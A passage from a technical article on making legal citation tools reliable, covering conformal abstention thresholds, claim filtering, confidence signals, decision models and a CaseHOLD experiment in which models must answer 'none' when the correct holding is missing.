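Few tools could support many citations at that level, so the lawyer has to provide the remaining reliability. If the lawyer reads every authority and catches nine in ten of the wrong ones, an error rate of 2% per citation falls to 0.2%, and the twenty-citation brief has a 96% chance of containing no wrong citations.

### Thresholds with a promised error rate

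Many users would struggle to put a number on k. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a self-driving car, where the penalty for handing control back to the driver is hard to quantify. They let the user set a maximum error rate instead. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes the resulting goal as maximizing coverage while keeping selective risk under that limit.

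A cap on the average error is looser than a threshold on each citation. In the table above, the top five stated probabilities imply an average error of 5.2%, so a 6% cap would let the tool show all five, including one with a 9% chance of being wrong by the tool's own estimate.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's method starts with examples whose answers are known, sorted by the model's confidence. It tries a threshold in the middle, counts the errors above it, and calculates how high the true error rate could plausibly be given that count. If that rate is under the target, the method tries a lower threshold. Otherwise, it tries a higher one. One of the 2017 tests set a 1% target for an image classifier that was right 93.5% of the time on small photographs in ten categories. The classifier answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong.

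Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, object that this search may fail to find a threshold that meets the target. Selective risk can rise as the threshold rises, as it does in the ten-citation table, and a binary search can then move in the wrong direction. The method's bound for the final threshold is still valid, so the user would at least know that the search had missed the target.

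Their own procedure is a conformal method, which means it sets thresholds from examples with known answers and makes no assumptions about how the model works. In a legal research tool with a 5% target, it would work as follows.

1. Collect research questions that resemble those the tool will face, say 199 of them.
2. Run the tool on each question and record its citation and its confidence score.
3. Have a lawyer mark every citation right or wrong.
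4. For each possible threshold, count the wrong citations that score at or above it. Call this number W.
5. Choose the lowest threshold for which (W + 1)/(199 + 1) is no more than 5%. Here W can be at most 9.
6. In use, show a citation if its score reaches the threshold, and otherwise leave a gap.

The extra 1 in step 5 allows for an error on the next question. It also sets a minimum size for the collection. A 5% target needs at least 19 questions, and a target of 0.25%, roughly what the twenty-citation brief required, needs at least 399. A stronger assurance would be to show with 95% confidence that a single threshold, fixed in advance, keeps errors below 0.25%. By the formula that Geifman and El-Yaniv use, that would take about 1,200 checked citations without a mistake.

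Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested their procedure in 2024 on Google's Gemini Pro, using puzzles about people's schedules and a target of at most 10% wrong answers. With 3,200 calibration questions and a score based on how often repeated answers agreed, the model declined 11% of the questions and answered 6.5% wrongly. With a score based on the model's own word probabilities, it declined twice as many, 22%, and answered 8.4% wrongly. Both error rates met the target.

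These error rates are shares of all questions, including the ones the model declined. If a tool meets a 5% target but shows a citation for only 40% of questions, as many as one in eight of those citations could be wrong. Two refinements, *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) and *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026), aim to control the error rate among the answers given, which is closer to what a lawyer wants to know.

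No choice of threshold can make up for a weak tool. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum share of answers that a tool must withhold when its error rate μ exceeds the target α:

(μ − α)/(1 − α).

The formula describes the best case, in which every withheld answer is wrong. If 25% of a tool's citations are wrong and the target error rate is 2%, the tool must withhold at least 23.5% of them. With an imperfect ranking, it must withhold more. Kotte also tried 716 combinations of model, task and confidence score, using open models of modest size. At strict targets, the most successful of three statistical tests certified a threshold for only 80 of them.

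### Deleting claims from an answer

The methods described so far accept or reject a whole answer. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, remove only the doubtful parts. Their system splits an answer into claims, scores each one, deletes those below a threshold and has the model rewrite what is left.

Setting the threshold requires a collection of answers whose claims a person has checked. For each answer, the method finds the lowest cutoff score that removes every false claim. With 99 answers and a 90% target, the threshold is the ninetieth of these scores, sorted from low to high. This guarantees that, on average, at least 90% of new answers will contain no false claims after filtering. The guarantee applies to whole answers, so it suits a brief better than a per-citation rate does.

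In tests between December 2023 and January 2024, only 25% to 30% of the short biographies GPT-4 wrote were entirely correct. Filtering removed about half of the claims and raised the share of entirely correct biographies to about 80%. In a biography of the journalist Michael Valpy, it removed his date and place of birth and his award nominations but kept his newspaper career. For an athlete called Luis Guillermo Rivera, it left only a statement of uncertainty and a suggestion to use a search engine.

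In the last step, Mohri and Hashimoto have the model merge the surviving claims into prose, so the reader of the Valpy biography can't see that anything is missing. A legal research tool should instead mark each deletion in its memo. The method also assumes that an answer is correct if every claim in it is correct, which is often untrue of legal rules. If the filter keeps "the employer must accommodate the disability" but deletes "unless this would cause undue hardship", the answer misstates the law. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) adds a requirement that the remaining claims form a coherent argument, which may help when the filter has deleted a step that supports a conclusion.

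Claim filtering still reduces coverage with newer models. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, applied it to GPT-6 Luna in a system that decides when to search again. In results published in October 2026, with a 95% target, only 51%, 36% and 17% of questions on three general-knowledge test sets still had any answer after filtering. An empty answer counts as correct because it contains no false claim, so the share of "fully supported" responses on the hardest set rose from 65% before filtering to about 98%. More than one in ten of the non-empty answers on that set still included an unsupported claim.

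Part of that loss probably comes from the small calibration sets. Rehman and Yeh calibrated on 30 questions at a time, so a 95% target sets the threshold at the highest of the 30 scores. One false claim with a very high score is then enough to delete most of what the system writes. A larger set would make the threshold less erratic, but the system would still need a score that separates supported claims from unsupported ones.

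### What the guarantees assume

Conformal guarantees assume exchangeability, which roughly means that if the next question were shuffled in among the calibration questions, nobody could tell which one was new. The guarantees also hold only on average. Mohri and Hashimoto warn that when calibration data cover several fields or groups of users, the error rate for any one of them may be far from the target. Suppose that 90% of a tool's questions concern federal cases, with 3% answered wrong, and 10% concern state regulations, with 23% answered wrong. The tool meets a 5% target exactly, but a lawyer who handles only regulations gets a wrong answer almost a quarter of the time.

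Moving to a new jurisdiction breaks the assumption outright. A tool calibrated on federal appeals may give equally high scores to citations on Ohio zoning, where it has less material and makes more mistakes. The threshold stays the same, and nothing alerts the user that the 5% no longer applies. In tests outside law, Kotte calibrated on one dataset and tested on another, and the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers.

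A change in the law can undermine the bound by making some answers in the answer key wrong. In the earlier example, nine of the 199 calibration questions had wrong citations above the threshold. If a supreme court then overrules a decision on which eight of the "right" citations above the threshold relied, 17 are wrong, and the bound rises from 5% to 18/200, or 9%. The real figure could be higher, since lawyers tend to ask about the rule that has just changed. Whoever maintains the tool would have to recheck the old answers as well as add new questions.

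Plausible falsehoods cause similar trouble. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) reports a test that replaced some of the true claims in answers with believable false ones written by GPT-5 nano. The share of filtered answers that were factual fell sharply, to below the target. An invented case with a realistic name and court is this kind of false claim.

The guarantee also depends on how a person or program graded the calibration answers. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) examines this problem for systems that turn questions into database queries, and notes that earlier conformal methods took their labels as given. In legal research, if the grader only checks that each case exists, a 5% bound limits fabricated cases but not misgrounded citations.

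Updating the threshold as results come in helps with slow change. In Kotte's tests on data that drifted over time, updating cut violations of the target from 60% to 4%. But it did no better than a fixed threshold on abrupt transfers between datasets, and a court decision that takes effect overnight looks more like an abrupt transfer than slow drift.

In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) designed a method for a single organisation, such as a law firm, whose questions and model keep changing. It continually runs a statistical test of each candidate threshold on the organisation's own results and adopts the most permissive one that has passed. Under their assumptions, which include a limit on how fast conditions change, there is a high probability that the error rate among released answers stays close to the target at all times, within a margin that shrinks as more answers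 are released. Legal-citation review is one of the four fields they study. However, the method counts as errors only what an automatic checker rejects, so it may again miss misgrounded citations. If the checker is fast enough to run before the user sees the draft, the tool could simply withhold every citation that fails. The method seems more useful when the verdict comes later, for example after a lawyer has read the case.

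### Tests on court decisions

Researchers have tried selective prediction on legal data mainly by forecasting outcomes at the European Court of Human Rights. *The Craft of Selective Prediction* (2024) found that larger models tended to be more overconfident than smaller versions. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (August 2026), by Saka, who works for the legal AI company JudicialMind, reports a system that either predicts whether the court found a violation or passes the case to a lawyer. On 1,000 cases, 96.8% of its unreviewed predictions were correct, and unreviewed errors amounted to 0.5% of all cases.

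Those two figures imply that the system decided only about one case in six by itself. The court had found a violation in 89.8% of the cases, so a program that always predicted a violation would have been right that often without any review. Confidence is also much easier to calibrate when choosing between two outcomes than when choosing an authority from millions.

A citation tool could easily repeat a mistake in Saka's experiments. The system combined evidence from Claude Opus 4.8 using the 89.8% base rate, although only half the cases in the sample were violations. The expected calibration error rose from about 0.16 to 0.46, while a simple average of the same model's scores left it at 0.16.

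## Getting a probability that a citation is right

To apply a threshold, a tool needs a probability for each citation, and the text of a model's reply does not contain one. A developer can compute one from the model's internal word probabilities, ask the model for a number, or repeat the question and count how often the answers agree. Since September 2026, a developer can also pass the citation to a decision model, which returns a probability for each listed option instead of writing text.

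Judging these signals takes two measures. The first, the expected calibration error from the earlier example, doesn't show whether right citations score higher than wrong ones. Researchers measure that with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right citation scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A perfect AUROC is 1, and random scores would average 0.5.

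The ten hypothetical citations on the risk–coverage curve included seven right and three wrong, which makes 21 right-wrong pairs. The wrong citation rated 0.92 scores below three of the right ones, the one rated 0.70 below six, and the one rated 0.30 below all seven. The right citation scores higher in 16 of the 21 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.76. Tool C from the calibration example rated everything at 75%, so its AUROC is only 0.5.

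Poor calibration is often easy to fix if a developer has enough checked examples to rescale the scores to match how often the citations are right. But rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order doesn't change the AUROC, so it doesn't make the scores better at separating right citations from wrong ones.

### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a citation gives the chance that the model would write exactly that string.

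Multiplying a model's token probabilities gives the probability that it will write a citation in those exact words, which can be low even when the citation is right. *Brown v. Board of Education* appears at both 347 U.S. 483 and 74 S. Ct. 686, so a model that knows the case well may divide its probability between two correct citations. Averaging the token probabilities instead can make a wrong citation look likely. The "v.", the "F.3d" and the parentheses are easy to predict from the format whether or not the case exists, and their high probabilities can hide the model's uncertainty about the volume and page.

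A better method shows the model its own answer, asks whether the answer is true, and reads the probability of the token "True". *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) reports that this score, known as P(True), predicted failures with an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.84 across eight settings. In law, the result would depend on the question, since "Is this a real case?" and "Does this case support the sentence?" can have different answers. Many commercial models don't provide token probabilities, so the method can't be used with them.

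### Stated confidence

Any chatbot can give a probability that a citation is right if the prompt asks for one. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) notes that this is possible even with closed models, because the model writes the number as ordinary text.

Stated confidence is often a poor guide to whether an answer is right. In *Knowing Without Naming*, its AUROC was only 0.50 to 0.59. The prompt told the models to use the full range and avoid round numbers, but they used only 3 to 19 different values, compared with 440 to 1,330 for P(True). A tool can't set a fine threshold with so few values.

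Demir found the same weakness on legal material. In a pilot for *Commit or Abstain?*, GPT-6 Luna had to choose which of several holdings fitted a passage from a court opinion, or answer that none did, and give its confidence from 0 to 100. When none fitted, it picked a holding anyway 60% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 91%. Its calibration error was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models that answered the same questions.

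A model's stated confidence also has little influence on what it does next. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested models with prompts that set a penalty for wrong answers and let them abstain. Raising the penalty hardly changed their behaviour. The tool's own software should therefore compare the stated confidence with the threshold. In Demir's pilot, discarding every answer with a stated confidence below 90% cut wrong picks to about the same level as a decision model's veto. Finding that cutoff required labelled examples, though, and anyone who took the numbers at face value would have thought 90% very strict.

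### Agreement among repeated samples

A developer can also run the same question several times at a higher temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random. The score is the share of these samples that match the main answer. If eight of ten samples name the same case as the main answer, the score is 0.8. The reasoning is that a model will give varying answers when it is guessing but will repeat a fact it has learned well.

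In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl, Magesh and colleagues used this method in an early study of calibration in law. They asked four models, all now obsolete, questions about real federal cases, such as which court decided a case or who wrote the opinion. They took each model's answer at temperature 0, drew ten more at temperature 1 and counted how many matched the first. The calibration error was 0.057 for PaLM 2, 0.099 for GPT-3.5, 0.190 for GPT-4 and 0.421 for Llama 2. All four were overconfident. GPT-4 made the fewest errors overall but was worse calibrated than PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5.

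Some individual results are odder than the averages. When asked for the citation of a federal trial court decision, PaLM 2 was wrong practically every time, but its calibration error was at most 0.002. It must have produced a different citation in nearly every sample, so its confidence score was close to zero, and almost any threshold would have withheld the invented citations. Llama 2 had the opposite problem. When the prompt included three worked examples, it answered that none of the real cases in the test existed. Its calibration error was at least 0.996, so the samples repeated the wrong answer almost every time.

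Agreement can't detect errors like Llama 2's because it measures only how often the model gives an answer, without checking that answer against the law reports. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of naming the same wrong case each time. In ten samples, there is about a 91% chance that at least nine will name that case, giving it a score of 0.9 or 1. Taking a thousand samples would only bring the score closer to 0.95.

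Consistent errors are common in law, partly because models favour famous answers. Llama 2, for example, named Justice Story as the author of far too many Supreme Court opinions. A model would probably be just as consistently wrong about an overruled rule that thousands of older opinions repeat. Dahl and colleagues also found a consistent error when they looked for contradictions between pairs of answers. GPT-3.5 tended to answer that a case had ended with the Supreme Court's decision, although many cases then go back to a lower court. It gave the same answer each time, so its answers did not contradict each other.

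Rewording the question between samples exposes some of these errors. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates questions that a model answers correctly under at least one wording from those it gets wrong under every wording. Rewording can't help with the second group. For the median question in the first group, only 17% of wordings drew the right answer from a Gemma model and 13% from a Llama model, so the most common answer could easily be wrong.

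Rescaling doesn't solve the problem either. In an earlier version of their paper, which did not cover GPT-4, Dahl and colleagues rescaled Llama 2's scores and reduced its calibration error from 0.453 to 0.060. Rescaling did this by pushing every score below 0.3, so a tool with a threshold of 0.8 would never have cited anything.

### Semantic entropy

Counting matching samples works for a case name but not for a sentence, because ten correct statements of a holding may use ten different wordings. To compute semantic entropy, a tool first groups the samples by meaning, usually with a second model that checks whether two answers imply each other. The entropy is minus the sum of p × ln p over the groups, where p is each group's share of the samples.

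If six of ten replies to the earlier question about disability and commuting amount to yes and four to no, the entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or 0.67. It would be 0 if all ten agreed, and 2.30 if all ten had different meanings. A developer still needs checked examples to turn these values into probabilities.

The grouping can go wrong in law, where a single word can change the rule. If the second model treats "the court may dismiss" and "the court must dismiss" as equivalent, the entropy is too low. Ten paraphrases of the same false holding form one group with an entropy of 0, so this method also misses consistent errors. In *Knowing Without Naming*, a related score based on the entropy of candidate answers predicted failures about as well as P(True).

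In the same paper, five other models' failures on the same question were a stronger predictor, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93. A working tool can't use this predictor directly, because calculating it requires the right answers. The result does suggest that different models tend to fail on the same questions, so agreement between two models is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

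### Decision models

A decision model takes a text, a question and a list of options, and returns probabilities that add up to 1. The options might be five possible holdings, or "supports" and "does not support". The company TypeSafe opened early access to the first of these models, Jev, on 15 September 2026. According to *Typed Decision Models* (2026), TypeSafe calls its training method "Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions" but has not published the architecture, the training data or the reward. Ordinary language models can do a similar job, as *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) argues. The developer labels the options with letters and reads the probability that the model assigns to each letter as the next token.

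In tests outside law, the probabilities are often good. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.028 over 279,925 answers to multiple-choice questions. In *General Decision Models* (2026), which covers 58 tasks, the strongest decision models were better calibrated than every generative model tested. When Jev judged other models' answers in *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), its probabilities separated right verdicts from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.88.

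Better calibration doesn't always help a user decide what to trust. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García, 2026) compared Jev with the generative model GPT-6 Sol on medical examination questions. Jev was better calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.063 against GPT-6 Sol's 0.146. Jev gave a probability of at least 90% on about half the questions and was right on 93.4% of those, but GPT-6 Sol was just as accurate when it answered a similar share. On harder diagnostic cases, Jev's AUROC was 0.645, lower than GPT-6 Sol's 0.768.

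Developers can also misread the output. Besides the probabilities, Jev returns a field called "confidence", for which *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) gives the formula. With K options and a highest probability of p, it is

(p − 1/K)/(1 − 1/K).

A threshold of 0.9 on this field requires a probability of 95% when there are two options and about 92% when there are six. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) found that, for similar models run through the Ollama software, the formula changed between two minor releases. A tool should set its threshold on the probabilities themselves.

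### Lists with no right option, or several

Because the probabilities must add up to 1, each one is the probability that an option is right, assuming that one of them is. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) tested this on cases from the European Court of Human Rights by asking three decision models which of ten articles of the European Convention on Human Rights had been violated. For cases with exactly one violated article, the models' calibration errors were only 1 to 3 percentage points. When none of the listed articles had been violated, average confidence was still 83% for Jev and 87% for both OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions and Liquid AI's d1. When a "none of the above" option was added, Jev chose it in only 37% of those cases, GPT-6 Luna Decisions in 17% and d1 in 7%.

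Legal research also produces lists with several good authorities. If five decisions support a point equally well, splitting the probability evenly gives each 20%, so none meets a threshold of 80%. In practice the split is uneven. When two to four articles had been violated, the gap between Jev's highest and lowest probabilities for the right answers averaged 58 points. When Munot gave the models five identical copies of one right answer, the gap between copies still averaged 17 to 79 points, depending on the model and task.

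The other options in a list can also affect the probability a model gives to a citation. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) added one option to a choice between a right label and a wrong one. On close questions, even an irrelevant option typically changed Jev's odds between the original two by a factor of about 1.2. With 255 options, the shift reached a factor of nearly three. A threshold tuned on lists of five cases may therefore be wrong for a search that returns fifty.

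A tool can avoid these problems by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each authority. That made Jev's scores almost independent of the other options, but the highest-scoring option was then right 8.7 percentage points less often. The yes-or-no probabilities were also less well calibrated in Munot's tests, with a calibration error between 8 and 18 points, excluding the very low probabilities.

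### CaseHOLD with the right holding removed

Demir's main experiment tests decision models on the legal version of this problem, using CaseHOLD, a dataset built from American court opinions. When judges cite a case, they often summarise its holding in parentheses. CaseHOLD removes the summary and offers five candidates: the one the court wrote and four similarly worded holdings from other citations.

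Demir used all 5,314 test items and added a sixth option, "none", for when none of the listed holdings was right. In 1,670 randomly chosen items, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, which made "none" the correct answer. One passage about remedies cites *In re Bernal*. With the real holding removed, all six generative models chose a substitute about claims and remedies not pursued in time, while three of the four decision models chose "none".

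The table gives the October 2026 results. The wrong-pick rate is the share of the 1,670 items with no right holding among the options for which the model chose a holding anyway. The false-abstention rate is the share of the 3,644 items with a right holding among the options for which the model chose "none". The AUROC measures how well the probability of "none" separates the two groups, so it is available only for decision models.

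| Model | Accuracy on original CaseHOLD | Wrong-pick rate | False-abstention rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Decision models* | | | | |
| Jev 1.14 | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% | 0.78 |
| d1-ultra | 84.9% | 41.0% | 9.5% | 0.86 |
| pplx-decider v1.2 | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% | 0.89 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 72.2% | 60.8% | 9.5% | 0.73 |
| *Generative models* | | | | |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% | – |
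| GLM 5.3 Flash | 74.6% | 61.6% | 7.0% | – |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 70.9% | 65.1% | 7.7% | – |
| GPT-6 Luna | 77.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% | – |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.4% | 85.6% | 2.1% | – |

Accuracy on the original task is a poor guide to how a model behaves when the answer is missing. Perplexity's pplx-decider and Gemini 3.8 Flash are tied on the original task, but pplx-decider has a much higher wrong-pick rate. It also has the best AUROC, so its problem is mainly its threshold for answering "none". Lowering that threshold to match Gemini's false-abstention rate of 4.2% would reduce pplx-decider's wrong-pick rate from 56.5% to 42.3%. Gemini's wrong-pick rate would still be lower, at 37.8%, but Gemini costs about 55 times as much per question and has no setting to adjust.

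Jev's low wrong-pick rate leaves out cases where the right holding was on the list and the model chose a different one, an error Jev made more often than Gemini. With both kinds of error included, the published figures imply that Jev cited a wrong holding in 18.1% of all items and Gemini in 18.7%. Jev also declined unnecessarily in 18% of all items, against 3% for Gemini. The cost ratio k would have to be about 25 before Jev alone was the better choice, and even that is uncertain because the difference in wrong citations is so small.

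### The agreement gate

Demir also combined generative and decision models. In one combination, the agreement gate, the tool accepts the generative model's answer only if a decision model chooses the same option, and otherwise sends the item to a person. Demir evaluated the combinations on 3,720 items and kept the rest to choose thresholds for the policies that needed them.

Gating Gemini with pplx-decider cut wrong citations from 18.4% of items to 9.4%. Unnecessary reviews, which are items sent to a person although the right holding was available, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Per 1,000 items, the gate prevents 90 wrong citations and adds 97 unnecessary reviews, so it lowers the total cost when k exceeds 97/90, or about 1.1. The table shows the total cost per 1,000 items for both policies and, for comparison, for a policy of never citing anything.

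| Policy | Wrong citations | Unnecessary reviews | Cost at k = 1 | Cost at k = 5 | Cost at k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone | 184 | 30 | 214 | 950 | 1,870 |
| Gemini with the gate | 94 | 127 | 221 | 597 | 1,067 |
| Cite nothing | 0 | About 686 | 686 | 686 | 686 |

The gate also stops being useful once k passes about 6, when citing nothing is better than using it. A lawyer who regards a wrong citation as ten times as bad as a review therefore needs a stricter policy. Demir's figures are consistent with this. At k = 10, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half of the items to review and kept wrong citations to about 2% or less.

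Demir's cost measure doesn't count a review when there was no right holding to find, whereas Chow's rule counts one for every gap. Counting all gaps raises the gate's break-even point from 1.1 to between 1.4 and 2.1, which is still low. A bigger concern is that about 15% of the holdings that pass the gate are wrong, compared with about 24% for Gemini alone.

Many errors remain because the two models often make the same mistake. In about half of the items where Gemini cited a wrong holding, pplx-decider picked the same one. The consistency problem therefore also occurs across models, and much of it would probably remain after adding a third similar model.

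Two other policies use thresholds. A veto accepts the generative model's answer unless the decision model's probability of "none" is too high. "System One first" uses the decision model's answer when its confidence is high enough and calls the generative model only for the rest, which mainly saves money. For every pair tested at k = 5, at least one combined policy beat both models used alone. GLM 5.3 Flash gated with pplx-decider gave wrong citations on 12.8% of items, fewer than Gemini alone, at about a ninth of Gemini's cost.

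### A version that runs on a firm's own computer

Many law firms can't send client material to outside services, so Demir tried to reproduce Jev's behaviour in Qwen3-8B, a small open model that a firm can run itself. Demir trained versions of it on 10,000 CaseHOLD items, again with some right holdings removed. One version learned to match Jev's probabilities for each option without seeing the right answers, while another learned from the right answers directly. Each training run took about 90 minutes on one graphics card.

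| Model | Accuracy with "none" option | Wrong-pick rate | False-abstention rate | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 43.6% | 21.8% | 58.1% | 0.66 | 0.504 |
| Trained on Jev's probabilities | 63.8% | 31.2% | 24.6% | 0.78 | 0.025 |
| Trained on right answers | 74.9% | 38.1% | 7.2% | 0.89 | 0.023 |
| Jev 1.14 | 63.9% | 30.1% | 26.2% | 0.78 | 0.056 |

The untrained model had the lowest wrong-pick rate in the study, but only because it answered "none" to most questions, including most of those it could have answered. Training on Jev's probabilities produced a model that closely copied Jev, including its mistakes, but had a smaller calibration error.

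Training on the right answers worked better by most measures. Those answers took almost no effort to collect here, because the judges had already written them in parentheses. Copying a decision model makes more sense for tasks where nobody has labelled the data, such as checking propositions in a firm's own briefs. Demir suggests collecting the teacher's probabilities on public documents, so that no client material leaves the firm.

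### How far the CaseHOLD results apply

The experiment creates one artificial kind of absence, in which a real holding from another case replaces the right one. In practice, a cited case may have been overruled, come from the wrong jurisdiction, or not exist. Detecting an overruled case requires information from outside the passage, so a good result on CaseHOLD is little evidence that a tool can do it. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) reports that Jev's probabilities flagged its own errors well, with an AUROC of 0.83, but that the AUROC fell to 0.53 when the error came from an out-of-date summary in the input. A search result that states a superseded rule is a similar input and may cause the same problem.

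Demir also chose the share of items missing the right holding, which was 31%. If that share were 10% and the models otherwise behaved the same way, Jev would cite a wrong holding more often than Gemini, in about 14% of items against 13%. The probabilities would also need adjusting, because a calibrated 50% chance of "none" in this test would correspond to only about 20% at the lower share.

The generative models in the study were small or cheap. They ran at the lowest reasoning setting above none, except GPT-4o-mini, which has no such setting, and each returned only the letter of its choice. The strongest models of late 2026 might decline more accurately, especially with time to reason. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* found that decision models did not match the best accuracy of step-by-step reasoning on a test of logical inference. But Demir cites evidence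 that more reasoning does not reliably improve abstention, so it is uncertain whether stronger models would do better or worse.

CaseHOLD is a single task in American case law, and the study used one prompt for each kind of model. The opinions are public, so the models may have seen them in training. Gemini picked the right holding 74% of the time when shown only the case's citation, compared with 20% for guessing. But replacing the names and citations with fictitious ones lowered the models' scores by at most 5.7 points, so they were mostly working from the passage. The choice between policies also depends on k, and Demir knows of no study that has measured k for legal research.

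The most serious doubt about decision models is whether their confidence falls when the input contains no relevant information. Demir cites an audit by Shankaranarayana, Runje and Jannink in which Jev's confidence sometimes stayed high on such inputs. Madrid-García also found that Jev chose "I don't know or cannot answer" for only 10.5% of the 162 medical questions where that was the correct answer.

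*Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026) measured the effect in a different decision model by deleting the decisive text from documents and leaving only boilerplate. The released model's average confidence was 57%, but a version trained further on long documents averaged 83%, close to its confidence when the evidence was present. A research tool with a threshold of 80% would have accepted many of that version's answers. Before choosing a threshold, developers can run the same check by removing the supporting passage from a set of opinions and seeing whether the probability drops.

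## Why language models guess, and what telling them to abstain changes

Every generative model in Demir's CaseHOLD test could answer "none", yet when the right holding was missing, the models picked a wrong one between 38% and 86% of the time. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces this kind of guessing to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate text, which leads to errors about facts it rarely or never saw. In the second, developers tune the model and measure progress with tests on which a guess has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

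### A case cited once

The first stage, pretraining, fits a model to a huge collection of text and produces a base model. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model will write some false statements even if the collection contains none. The proof compares writing with an easier task, which is judging whether a given statement is true. Any language model can serve as a judge: accept a statement if the model's probability of writing it is above a cutoff, and reject it otherwise. Suppose this judge faces a test in which half the statements are true and half are random falsehoods. The model's error rate in writing is then tied to its error rate in judging:

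writing error ≥ 2 × (judging error) − V/E − δ.

V and E are the numbers of possible valid and false responses, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the training text at the cutoff. Both subtracted terms are small for a base model when there are many possible false responses. Nothing in the name *Aves v. Shah* indicates page 762 of volume 997, so a model that has never seen the citation can't tell it from a million others. Its judging error is then close to 50%, so its writing error is close to 100%.

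For facts that follow no pattern, the paper gives a bound based on how many of them the training text mentions exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The same calculation works for case law. Suppose the training text states the citation of a case 100 million times, and 20 million of those are the only mention of the case concerned. With N as the number of mentions, the bound is

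error rate ≥ 20% − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

There are over a million combinations of volume and page, so the second term is negligible. The third is about 1.5 percentage points. If δ is also negligible and people ask about cases as often as the text mentions them, the base model will give a wrong citation at least 18.5% of the time. With only 10,000 mentions, the third term would be 90 points and the bound would be useless.

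The share of facts seen once matters because it provides an estimate of the share not seen at all, a method that Kalai and colleagues credit to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the mentions so far concerned a case that appeared nowhere else, about a fifth of the next batch should concern new cases. The theorem holds even if a model correctly reproduces every citation it has seen, including those it saw only once, and fails only on the rest. A real model may also fail to reproduce a citation it saw once, which would add to the errors.

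The bound applies better to citations than to holdings. A citation's volume and page number are nearly arbitrary, although the volume gives a clue to the year. A holding often follows from general legal principles, so a model may state it correctly for a case it has never seen, or give an equally plausible holding that the court never reached.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, does not rule out calibrated abstention, because it uses "calibration" to mean how closely a model's output matches the statistics of its training text. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and said "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, but it would be badly calibrated in that sense. A tool can also use a base model's probabilities to decide which of the model's statements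 to withhold.

### Tests that reward a guess

The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant, and developers could use it to teach the model to decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore scores 0.01 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. In Chow's rule, this scoring corresponds to k = 1 and a threshold of zero.

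Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but under its instructions an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer containing invented details. Adding a search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still scores better on average when the search finds nothing convincing. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers in the main tests.

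This second part of the argument is weaker than the first. It proves what a model would do to maximise its score and shows that many tests score this way, but it doesn't include an experiment that trains models under different grading. Missing facts are also only one cause of error, and the paper lists others, including falsehoods in the training text and models too weak for the task. The theory sorts each response into right, wrong or "I don't know", so a memo with one false citation counts the same as a memo with ten.

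### LegalCiteBench

*LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, May 2026) tested how 21 models behave when they have to supply American case citations from memory. The benchmark contains 23,646 items drawn from 1,000 court opinions of the past decade. All scores in the table are out of 100.

| Task | Items | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the authorities an opinion cited, given a question based on it | 4,899 | 0.06 | 6.80 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
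| Complete a partial list of those authorities | 4,899 | 0.83 | 6.35 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Find and correct an error in a citation | 5,474 | 41.08 | 75.59 (SaulLM-54B) |
| Name the case behind an anonymous set of facts | 1,997 | 34.62 | 74.00 (GPT-5 mini) |
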